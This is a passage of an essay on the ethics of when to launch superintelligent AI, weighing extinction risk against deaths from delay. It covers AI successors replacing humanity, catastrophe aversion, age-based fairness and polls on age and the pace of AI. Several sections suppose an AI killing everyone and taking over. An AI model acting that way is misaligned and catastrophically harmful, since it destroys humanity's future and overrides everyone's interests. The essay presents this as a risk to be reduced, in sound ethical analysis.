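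Someone could ignore space settlement altogether and still conclude that future generations outweigh the deaths from a moderate delay. Suppose a ten-year delay lowered the total risk of extinction, from AI and everything else, by one percentage point, and each of the 696 million people who died in that decade lost 1,400 years of life. The delay would save more years of life than were lost if humanity, having avoided extinction, lasted more than about another 12,000 years at its present size, and our species has already existed for some 300,000 years.

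One could also refuse to count very small probabilities. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses rules that let regulators ignore risks below some cutoff. Such rules save time, but many chemicals can each fall below the cutoff and together pose a serious danger. Likewise, an AI developer that ignored a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction from each new system would run a total risk of almost 10% over 1,000 systems. Nor would a cutoff remove the argument for delay, since the disputed risks are a few per cent or more.

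Refusing to accept any added risk of extinction for a smaller benefit creates its own problems. Stefánsson considers a project that would raise the world's income by 0.1% but slightly increase the risk of extinction. Standard decision theory allows the project if the added risk is small enough, which some people find hard to accept. But people regularly risk their lives for small gains, for example by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. A rule against any added risk of extinction would also be hard to apply to AI, because both launching and waiting carry some risk of extinction.

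### If AI successors took humanity's place

In his most distinctive argument, Barnett accepts that the distant future matters. He says that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the universe empty, but an AI that killed everyone would remain and could build its own civilisation and spread through space. If that civilisation's members could have good lives, most of the value that Bostrom wanted to protect would survive. The deaths of eight billion people would still be a disaster, but one comparable in scale to the deaths that AI medicine might prevent.

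He compares the change to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. He suspects that many advocates of delay really want to preserve the human species for its own sake, which a utilitarian has no special reason to do.

One reply is that the successors might not be conscious. A civilisation with brilliant technology but no experiences would contain no happiness, so replacing humanity with it would be as bad as leaving the universe empty. Barnett thinks this reply gives biology an unjustified special status. Many of his opponents also believe that the right computation would produce consciousness, whatever it ran on. Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 lives assumes that simulated people have experiences, so anyone who uses it to argue for delay can't also say that no machine could be conscious. They can still say that only some machines would be conscious, and that an AI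 built to carry out tasks might not be.

The successors' values are a second source of doubt. One of Barnett's critics expects AI to have different values from ours, and so to make a world that is worse by human standards. Barnett answers that the critic is assuming human standards are the right ones. He thinks an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse, and without evidence he would suspend judgment.

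The outcome is uncertain, but there is some reason to expect more good lives if humans stay in charge than if an AI kills them and takes over. An AI that had killed eight billion people to get its way would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, which is some evidence that it would treat any conscious beings it created badly. Humans have a poor record too, especially with animals, but they care about happiness to some degree, and a future full of good lives is more likely if someone in charge wants one.

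A small change to Binder's model shows how much the argument could matter. Let *s* be the average value of a future run by AI successors, as a fraction of the value of a human future. The launch-now threshold becomes *μ*/(*μ* + *r*) divided by 1 − *s*. The table again starts from a 50% risk of AI killing everyone, with safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% from other disasters. It assumes those disasters would leave no successors.

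| Value of the successors' future, compared with a human one | Launch-now threshold | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Half as much | 1.9% | 31 years |
| Nine-tenths as much | 9.4% | 16 years |
| 99% as much | 94% | None |

If the two futures were equally good, the impersonal view would favour launching at once whatever the risk, since even a takeover would secure a valuable future against asteroids and pandemics. Only the living would have a reason to wait. Barnett gives their interests great weight, so he would still accept a short delay that greatly lowered the risk.

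The argument works only if the successors' future would be, on average, nearly as good as ours. If there is an even chance that they would have no experiences, and their future would otherwise be as good as a human one, the average is only half as good as ours. The best wait is then still 31 years. The possibility that successors would be conscious and happy is therefore a reason to wait somewhat less, but we would have to be much more confident of it to remove the impersonal case for delay.

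Barnett adds that machines may take control eventually whatever we do, in which case a delay would only postpone the change. But people could use the delay to influence which machines take over and what they value. An AI that inherited the world after careful work on its values might create a much better future than one that seized it by force.

### Everyone at once or the same number separately

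If we don't count future people, is it still worse for everyone to die together than for the same number to die separately? Jones considers a 10% risk of extinction no worse than the death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way.

A LessWrong reader compared a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction to killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest long lives. The reader thought anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children and rebuild. Since killing 97% of people is plainly horrible, the gamble must be at least as bad.

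That conclusion follows only if the certain killing is horrible because of how many people die. Part of the horror seems to come from sacrificing most people to benefit a few. In the gamble, everyone faces the same risk for the same possible reward, and nobody benefits from another person's death. Someone could therefore find the certain killing worse even though it leaves survivors.

Economists call a preference for spreading deaths out "catastrophe aversion". *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread of possible death tolls. The paper quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they split up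 among the planes. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all live, and otherwise all four die and none of them is left to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together.

The opposite choice can be better when other people depend on the possible victims. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with only two doctors, where losing one would be sad but losing both would be a catastrophe for the patients. This is a good reason to fear a disaster that kills most of humanity, because the survivors would lose the farms, hospitals and governments they rely on. It does not apply to extinction, because no one who depended on the victims would be left.

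Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results. People preferred the more catastrophic risk in 13 of them and the less catastrophic risk in three, and the other three were mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300.

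These results are weak evidence about human extinction. Most of the studies concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and small changes in wording can reverse the answers. A well-known experiment asked people to choose between a health programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when the same results were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people may be unable to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, so that 1,000 deaths seem less than ten times as bad as 100. That would explain the survey answers even if each death matters equally.

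The usual social welfare formulas give no extra weight to catastrophe. A formula can add that weight by applying a flattening curve, such as a square root, to the average outcome for the whole population. With a square root, a 10% risk of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 19% of people, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. This would lower the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model only from 97% to 83%, so it would still permit very large gambles when the alternative is never to launch.

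### What makes extinction seem uniquely bad

Another possible difference is that people who die of ordinary causes leave behind others who can continue what they cared about. Scheffler (2024) calls the survival of other people after one's death the "afterlife", and argues that it matters to us in its own right and gives purpose to much of what we do now.

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes one of the thought experiments behind this claim. Scheffler takes it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years and the last people are growing old. Nobody dies early, yet the prospect seems terrible. Scheffler concludes that humanity's disappearance would do more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to value other things.

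The example is a fairly good test of whether extinction is bad apart from the number killed, but people may react to it for several reasons. They might dread an old age without carers, grieve for children they wanted or regret the loss of future generations. The example is also a poor guide to a launch that suddenly kills everyone, because nobody would live through the decline.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested such judgments by asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who chooses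 the second must find extinction bad for some reason beyond the number of people it kills.

Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and in another it killed zebras. In a third, people were reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth they were told that this future would be better than today in every way. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they chose the second step.

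| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| The future would be a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The results are much the same for the 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 students, although the American result for infertility could be due to chance. Without a prompt, most people focus on the immediate deaths, which is consistent with a person-affecting view. When they think about what extinction would prevent, many more find it uniquely bad. This suggests that people who find extinction uniquely bad do so mostly because of the lost future, rather than because everyone dies at once.

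The utopia version is also the closest to the choice about AI. People who make the mortality argument for speed assume that a successful launch would make life much better, so they can't easily cite answers to the basic question, which did not include such a future. But the experiment does not show that people would accept deaths among the living to protect that future. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly toward yes.

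### Choosing when unsure which ethics is right

Many people find something right in both impersonal and person-affecting ethics. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a mixed view might favour either speed or safety, depending on what it added to utilitarianism. For someone unsure which kind of ethics is right, the best pace also depends on how they combine the two.

One method is to give each view a probability and choose the date with the highest expected value. If both views measure value in lives or years of life, the impersonal view almost always determines the date, because it includes so many more of either. Even a 1% chance that it is right would give 10^23 future people the weight of 10^21, more than 100 billion times the number now alive. The best date would be almost exactly the one Binder's rule gives.

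This seems to give too much weight to a view that the person thinks is probably wrong. An alternative is to scale the two views so that losing everything that matters on one counts as much as losing everything that matters on the other. In the standard example, someone who finds the views equally likely should then wait about 22 years. With 90% confidence in the impersonal view, the wait is about 31 years, and with 10% confidence it is 17 or 18. Neither view determines which scale is right, and that choice affects the date more than almost any reasonable change in the probabilities.

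A moral parliament, which Bostrom favours, avoids the need to choose a scale. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates debate and vote. If they simply vote on a date, a view with more than half the seats wins, so a small change in confidence could move the launch by decades. The table compares the methods, assuming safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1%.

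| Method | Best wait from a 50% risk | From a 5% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-affecting view alone | 17 years | None |
| Impersonal view alone | 38 years | 16 years |
| Expected value in lives, 1% confidence in the impersonal view | About 38 years | About 16 years |
| Equal scales, equal confidence | 22 years | 3 years |
| Parliament with a simple majority vote | 17 or 38 years | None or 16 years |

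When the risk is high, every method recommends a long wait. The disagreement between methods matters more at a risk of 5%, where the choice is between launching today and waiting 16 years.

Delegates who could bargain would probably settle between the extremes, because the first few extra years give the impersonal delegates most of what they want and take the least from people now alive. If the risk starts at 50%, moving the launch from 17 to 22 years raises humanity's chance of success from 90% to 93%, while the share of people now alive who can expect to survive both the wait and the launch falls only from 79% to 77%. Waiting the full 38 years would add just two more points to humanity's chance but cut that share to about 62%.

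The delegates could also trade across issues. Those with person-affecting views might accept a later launch in return for much more spending on anti-ageing medicine or cryonics. If medicine cut the death rate of people now alive to 0.1% a year without superintelligence, the same as the background risk of extinction, even someone who counted only the living would want to wait at least 38 years.

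## Whether the old or the young have the stronger claim

Most of the calculations so far add up years of life and count each year equally, whoever gets it. But if an early launch helps the old and a late one helps the young, the date with the highest total could be unfair to one group. A fair choice may have to give some people's gains and losses more weight than others'.

### Priority to the worse off

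Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is different from saying that a hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, and who would benefit from the money as much as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off moves the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the miserable tend to do best with an early launch. He notes a slight effect in the other direction, because giving extra weight to the old also gives extra weight to the grandchildren they care about.

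Whether the old or the young have the stronger claim depends on what makes someone worse off. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, point out that being worse off can mean lacking good things now or lacking them over a whole life. An 80-year-old is worse off in the first sense because they are close to death, while a 20-year-old is worse off in the second because they have had far less life. Doctors who use the first meaning treat the sickest patients first, and those who use the second treat the youngest first.

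Bostrom considers four ways of using lifespan to decide who is worse off.

| What makes a person worse off | Whom it favours | Effect on the launch date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having fewer years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | The young | Later, though sick people of any age may still need speed |
| Having a shorter total lifespan | Whoever would die youngest without AI | Earlier in rich countries, according to Bostrom, and unclear in poor ones |
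| Not having reached about 70 | The young | Much later |

### The 10-year-old and the 20-year-old

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and the only dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Their claims seem equal, as the total-lifespan measure implies, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has fewer years left.

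The example is a good objection to counting only the years a person has already lived. But it can't settle the dispute between old and young, because both patients would have the same total lifespan. Suppose instead that the disease will kill a 20-year-old at 22 and an 80-year-old at 82, and that the dose would give either of them 20 more years. Most people would probably treat the 20-year-old, even though both have equally little time left. Total lifespan explains that choice but years left does not, so this version counts against using years left, the measure that most clearly favours a fast launch.

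If the 20-year-old in Bostrom's example has a stronger claim, it may be because the 10-year-old can wait longer. If a second dose arrived in 15 years, treating the 20-year-old now would save both. Persad and colleagues criticise the rule of treating the sickest first because it assumes shortages are temporary. Donor organs are always scarce, so saving someone later means depriving someone else.

Safe AI is more like a treatment that will be easier to get later, provided safety work makes progress. With such a treatment, it seems better to help the old first, since a doctor can treat one patient today and another in 15 years. An AI launch would expose everyone to the risk at once, so launching early for the sake of the old would take away the young's chance to wait.

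### Who has the shorter total lifespan

Bostrom thinks that in rich countries people aged about 80 have the shortest total lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most newborns will. He therefore expects the total-lifespan measure to favour speed.

Actual death rates make this doubtful. At today's US rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live to about 79 and an 80-year-old to about 89, because the 80-year-old has already survived the ages at which many people die. If death rates at every age fell by 1% a year, the figures would be about 84 and 90. If they fell by 2% a year, the 20-year-old could expect to live longer, to about 92 compared with 90. In both cases, a 60-year-old would expect a shorter total life than an 80-year-old.

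The gains in European life expectancy before 2011 correspond roughly to death rates falling by 2% a year, and the slower gains since then correspond to a fall of about 1.25% a year. If the slower pace continues, today's 20-year-olds will on average have shorter lives than today's 80-year-olds, and giving priority to people with short lives will favour delaying AI development.

Bostrom is right that a breakthrough against ageing achieved without superintelligence would change this. Anyone who died before it arrived would have a far shorter life than anyone who survived to receive it, so the old would have a strong claim to priority, even though everyone else would lose less by waiting.

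### Fair innings and a full life

Philosophers and health economists have argued for decades about whether age should matter when hospitals have to choose whom to save. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, begins with an argument against using age at all. Everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that will be. A person with six months left therefore suffers the same injustice as anyone else if others cut that time short.

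Harris then sets out the "fair innings" argument that everyone is entitled to an equal chance of reaching some reasonable age, such as 70. Years beyond that are a bonus that others may cancel if necessary to help someone else reach that age. But a 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can say that 40 already looks like a fair innings to her. Harris would therefore apply the rule only when it is impossible to save both people and one is clearly near old age while the other clearly is not.

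Williams (1997) argues in *Intergenerational Equity* that quality of life should count as well as length, so a person who reaches 70 after decades of illness may not have had a fair innings. He concludes that fairness requires favouring the young even more than efficiency does.

Bostrom's fourth measure, which he calls the "full cup", rests on a stronger claim, that life much beyond 70 has little value to the person living it. Using this measure would delay a launch considerably, because centuries of extra life would be worth little and the young would be risking their first 70 years. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. A healthy 90-year-old with friends and plans has as much reason to want another year as anyone.

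This is a convincing argument that later years have value, but someone could still think that the first 70 matter more. A modest preference for those earlier years would change little when a launch offers 1,400 years. A 20-year-old has 50 years before reaching 70 and could hope for about 1,350 after that. Each of the 50 would have to count 27 times as much as a later year for the two periods to matter equally.

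### When the treatment offers centuries

The fair innings argument was designed for treatments that add a few years to a life of ordinary length. In *Intimations of Immortality*, Harris (2002) considers how it would apply if treatment could stop ageing. People past the fair innings threshold would no longer need care to stay alive, so enforcing the threshold would mean programming their cells to start ageing again or killing them, and nobody had used the argument to defend killing. Harris adds that if children were born immune to ageing, "immortality might in fact be the fair innings".

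*The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion. If lifespan depends only on what medicine can do, the fair innings argument can no longer justify denying care to people who have lived longer than normal. Wagland describes a version that avoids this problem by requiring fair access to the means of living long instead of equal lifespans, but it gives the old a claim to the new treatments too.

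Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives" system for scarce treatments such as donor hearts. It gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40. Infants rank lower because they have not yet formed long-term plans or received years of care and education. Allocation also depends on how long patients would live if treated and how many people doctors could save, and a lottery may decide between similar patients.

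The complete lives system lets each society define a complete life. If that came to mean 1,400 years, a 20-year-old would have had about 1% of one and an 80-year-old about 6%, so both would be far short of a complete life. If treatment restored both to youth, they would also have the same number of years to gain. The system would then give the young almost no advantage. It clearly favors them only if a complete life still means about 70 or 80 years.

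*Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels 1983) defends some age limits by treating them as choices within a single life. A prudent person with a fixed lifetime allowance of health care might reserve the most expensive life-saving treatment for their younger years and spend the savings on better support in old age. An age limit differs from rationing by race or sex because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old under it.

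This defence does not apply to AI, because a launch happens only once. Today's 80-year-olds were never 20 under a policy that delayed AI to protect the young, so such a policy would disadvantage them now without ever having benefited them. Brauer (2009) notes in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* that Daniels distinguishes fairness between age groups from fairness between people born at different times. Choosing a launch date raises a problem of fairness between people born at different times.

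A related idea still works, and gives no special priority to the old or the young. Suppose a prudent person had to choose the date without knowing their own age, and had an equal chance of being anyone now alive. They would choose the date that gives the highest average life expectancy, which in the standard example meant waiting about 17 years.

### How much death harms people of different ages

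On the simplest account, death harms people in proportion to the good life they lose. But this implies that the worst time to die is right after coming into existence. McMahan argues in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* that the harm also depends on how closely a person is connected to their future self through memories, plans and character. A newborn has hardly any such connections, so death is a smaller misfortune for it than for a young adult.

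For a very long life, this works like the earlier weighting in which each year counts 1% less than the one before. A life expectancy of 1,400 years then counts as about 93 years, the 57 years an average 20-year-old can expect without AI as about 43, and the 80-year-old's 8.5 years as about eight. In a choice between launching now and never, the 20-year-old's break-even risk would fall from 96% to about 54%, but the 80-year-old's only from 99% to about 91%.

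According to *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), McMahan also thinks death is less of a misfortune for people who have already had more from life. If a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old each lose 20 years, the 20-year-old suffers the greater misfortune. Bostrom's example of the two patients does not refute this, because both would die at 30. The claim also holds if people could live for centuries. If an AI launch killed both young and old, they would lose equally long futures, but the young would have had less life already.

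### Two people and two launch dates

In this example, an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old face US death rates. The risk of catastrophe from launching AI starts at 50%, and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. People could launch AI after three years, which is best for the 80-year-old, or after ten. As before, survivors of a successful launch live another 1,400 years on average.

| | Launch after 3 years | Launch after 10 years |
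| --- | --- | --- |
| 80-year-old's chance of living to the launch and surviving it | 54% | 36% |
| 20-year-old's chance | 63% | 82% |
| Expected years of life, both people together | 1,650 | 1,660 |
| The same, with the 80-year-old's years counting 1.5 times | 2,030 | 1,915 |
| The same, with the 20-year-old's years counting 1.5 times | 2,095 | 2,235 |
| 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70 | 61% | 79% |
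| Expected number of the two who reach 500 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two launch dates give nearly equal total years of life, so giving even a little priority to the worse-off person determines which date is better. The earlier launch is better if the worse-off person is the one with fewer years left, but the later launch is better if that person is the one who has lived less or the one with the shorter total lifespan at today's death rates.

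Counting 70 years as a fair innings favours the later launch, because the 80-year-old has already lived that long. Without a launch, the 20-year-old would have slightly less than an 80% chance of reaching 70. Launching after ten years leaves that chance about the same, but launching after three cuts it to 61%. If a fair innings were 500 years instead, the two launch dates would again be equally good.

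Bostrom judges who is worse off by how long people would live without AI. A prioritarian could instead use how long they actually live. If a launch after three years kills everyone, the 20-year-old dies at 23 and the 80-year-old at 83. One way to give priority to short lives is to score each person by the square root of their total lifespan. Saving the 20-year-old then counts about 12% more than saving the 80-year-old, which favours the later date.

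The example also exaggerates the influence of the old by having one person of each age, when only about a tenth of living people are 65 or over. Even if all of them lost as much from the later launch as the 80-year-old, and everyone else gained only as much as a 60-year-old, the older group's interests would have to count about five times as much as other people's for the earlier date to be better.

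When the risk starts at 10%, waiting ten years instead of three raises the 20-year-old's chance by three percentage points and lowers the 80-year-old's by 36. Counting total years now strongly favours the earlier launch. A strict fair-innings rule would still choose the later one because it gives the 80-year-old's loss no weight, which is a good reason not to let that rule decide by itself.

### Killing some people and failing to save others

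When a hospital gives its only donor heart to someone else, the patient who misses out dies of a disease they already had. An early launch, by contrast, could kill healthy people who would otherwise have lived for decades. It would also expose the young to that danger for a benefit they could have had later at a lower risk. With a 50% starting risk, a launch after three years has a 36% chance of killing the 20-year-old, compared with 17% after ten. The 20-year-old would have less than a 1% chance of dying while waiting the extra seven years.

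The old also have a serious complaint about delay. The delay raises the 80-year-old's chance of dying before the launch from 15% to 56%, and the death may be from a disease that AI would have cured. A government that enforces the delay stops others from helping, which is worse than failing to help, just as blocking an ambulance is worse than not calling one.

The size of the risk to other people matters. An ambulance driver trying to save a patient may go through a red light, which puts others in a little danger, but may not race along a crowded pavement. The table shows what would happen on average to 100 people aged 80 and 100 aged 20.

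| | Launch after 3 years | Launch after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die of ordinary causes before the launch | 16 | 57 |
| Killed by the launch, if the risk starts at 50% | 67 | 25 |
| Killed by the launch, if the risk starts at 10% | 13 | 5 |

With the higher starting risk, about the same number of people die whether the launch is earlier or later, so anyone who thinks killing people is even slightly worse than letting them die should prefer the later launch. McMahan's view supports applying this argument equally to the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old, since he holds that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect them, however little time they have left.

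With the lower starting risk, waiting prevents eight killings but allows 41 more people to die of ordinary causes. The delay would be justified only if each killing counted about five times as much as a death from ordinary causes. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. That judgment is strongest when the victim has nothing to gain, whereas the 20-year-old here would have a 92% chance of a very long life even with the earlier launch.

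## What surveys show about age and the pace of AI

When pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast, older people usually say yes at least as often as younger people. Yet if people chose a launch date to suit their own lifespans, the old would want AI sooner than the young. In a calculation that assumed a 50% starting risk and American death rates, the best wait was three years for an 80-year-old and 29 years for a 20-year-old.

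### Views on the current pace

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. Age made almost no difference, with between 61% and 65% of every age group saying too quickly (Pew Research Center, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

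Other polls do find an age difference, but older people are more wary of the pace of AI, which is the opposite of what self-interest predicts. In a poll for The Economist on 9–11 May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, with people over 65 the most likely to think so. Three weeks later, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January. Six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and voters over 65 were more likely to say so than those under 30, though Fox's report gives no percentages by age.

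Australians show the same pattern. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), from the Safe AI Campaign, reports an online survey of 2,010 adults in January. The campaign wants stricter rules, but its question about the "introduction of AI" was neutral and offered answers from much too fast to much too slow.

| Poll | Everyone who said too fast | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
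| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | 63% | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, US, May 2026 | 71% | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Safe AI Campaign, Australia, January 2026 | 63% | 57% (under 30) | 74% (60 and over) |

Pew's and YouGov's results may differ partly because the polls offered different answers. In YouGov's May poll, the three answers about pace add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who were unsure. Pew let people say they were unsure, and older people tend to choose that answer more often. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people over 65 were not sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. If 63% of both groups said AI was moving too fast, but 10% of the young and 25% of the old were unsure about the pace, the figures among people with an opinion would be 70% and 84%, a gap about as large as YouGov's.

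The self-interest prediction is that older people will want less delay than younger people do, and these polls show no sign of that. A majority saying "too fast" does not by itself contradict the prediction, because older people can also benefit from delay. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, even a 70-year-old American should want to wait seven years. Very few people of any age want AI to speed up. Americans over 65 make up more than a fifth of adults, so even if everyone who told Pew that AI was advancing too slowly were over 65, they would be only about a tenth of that age group.

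One poll does show more support for speed among older people. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Respondents chose between careful development, to manage risks to the United States, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to choose rapid advancement. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to choose it. The question mentioned China but not medicine, so the older voters may have been thinking about China rather than their own health.

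The Australian survey covered a different trade-off. People who first chose a balanced approach to regulation had to say which way they leaned. Counting their answers, 69% of all respondents preferred strict rules that limit risk "even if it slows innovation". Only 11% of people aged 60 or over preferred minimal rules, compared with 31% of those under 30. Older people therefore leaned towards speed when the alternative was falling behind China, but towards caution when the alternative was weaker regulation, which suggests that they don't have a stable preference for faster AI.

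### Disliking AI and wanting it slower

Young Americans are more pessimistic than older ones about what AI will do, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are the keenest to slow it down. The table compares the two groups' answers to several questions. The figures come from Pew's surveys and from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, in February–March and June–July.

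| Question | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be bad for society over 20 years (Pew, February) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| AI will be bad for the US over 10 years (Annenberg, June–July) | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| Worried about losing work or hours to AI (Annenberg, February–March) | 29% | 44% | 28% | 8% |
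| AI will be good for medical research (Annenberg, February–March) | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| Ever use chatbots (Pew, February) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

People can think AI is moving too fast without thinking it is bad. At least 61% of Americans over 65 told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 35% expected it to harm society on balance. So at least a quarter of Americans over 65 thought AI was advancing too quickly but did not expect it to do more harm than good. They may want time to learn how to use it, or time for laws to catch up. People can also expect AI to do harm but doubt that a different pace would change much.

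Worry about jobs explains some of the pessimism among the young. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that, in its survey with Bentley University, 75% of adults aged 18 to 29 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 62% in 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Generation Z, born from the late 1990s onwards, was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has lost a job to AI, although research suggests such losses are much rarer than people think.

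Most people over 65 no longer have a job to lose to AI (73% of those in Annenberg's survey were not working). An older person can therefore be unworried about AI's effect on jobs and still want AI to slow down for other reasons. Similarly, a young person's fear for their career is no evidence of how they would weigh a risk of extinction against a cure for ageing.

Differences in AI use could account for most of the age gap in the Australian survey. Of people who used AI tools, 52% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 80% of those who did not. About 77% of Australians under 30 used the tools, but only 27% of those aged 60 or over did. If age had made no difference among users or among non-users, 58% of the younger group and 72% of the older group would have said AI was moving too fast. The actual figures were 57% and 74%. But people's views may instead determine whether they use AI,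 because those who dislike it have less reason to try it. And Pew found no age gap in views of the pace even though young Americans are nearly three times as likely as older ones to use chatbots.

Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to believe that AI will improve medicine, which is the belief that matters most to the mortality argument. Among people over 65, 63% expect AI to be good for medical research and 9% expect it to be bad, compared with 43% and 25% of those under 30. Older people, who have the most to gain from early cures, are thus fairly confident that AI will help to find them, yet they still do not ask for more speed. But expecting AI to help medical research is a much weaker belief than expecting it to cure ageing within one's own lifetime, and a 75-year-old who expects better cancer drugs in 20 years has no selfish reason to hurry.

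The polls don't always agree about which age group is more negative. Pew found that 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for them personally and 20% expected it to be good. YouGov's June poll found that 45% of adults under 45 expected a positive effect on their own lives and 32% a negative one, though the two age groups don't match exactly. The polls also conflict on new data centres, which AI companies need to keep up the pace. Young adults were the most opposed to having one nearby in Annenberg's poll, at 70% compared with 57% of people over 65, but the least opposed in YouGov's, at 50% compared with 62% of everyone older.

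One possible reason is that YouGov uses volunteers who sign up to its panel, while Annenberg selects its panel at random, which makes it harder for unusually keen or online young people to dominate the sample. Only 213 people under 30 responded to Annenberg's later survey, so its age differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Age, birth cohort and recent events

A 70-year-old in 2026 has fewer years left than a 25-year-old, but also grew up without computers. If the two disagree about AI, a single survey cannot show whether age or upbringing is responsible. The self-interest prediction is about age, so it implies that today's 25-year-olds will want faster AI when they are 70, if it hasn't arrived by then. If the difference comes from upbringing, they may keep the views they have now.

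Repeated surveys help, but their results can also reflect events that change everyone's mind at about the same time. The effects of age, year of birth and such events are hard to separate because a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the longest series on AI, ending with a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

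| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups fell from 20 percentage points in 2024 to four in 2026. Growing two years older can't have caused that. The arrival of a new generation is unlikely to explain much of it either, because only two of the twelve birth years in the 18–29 group changed, replacing about a sixth of its members. Even if nobody who left had been concerned and everyone who joined was, the share of the group that was concerned would have risen by about 17 points. It rose by 16, so newcomers could explain the whole rise only in a case close to that extreme. Most of the rise probably came from young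 people changing their minds.

Gallup's figures show this even more clearly. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Over two years, about a sixth of the group is replaced as people age in and out, which could account for at most about 17 points of that 20-point rise.

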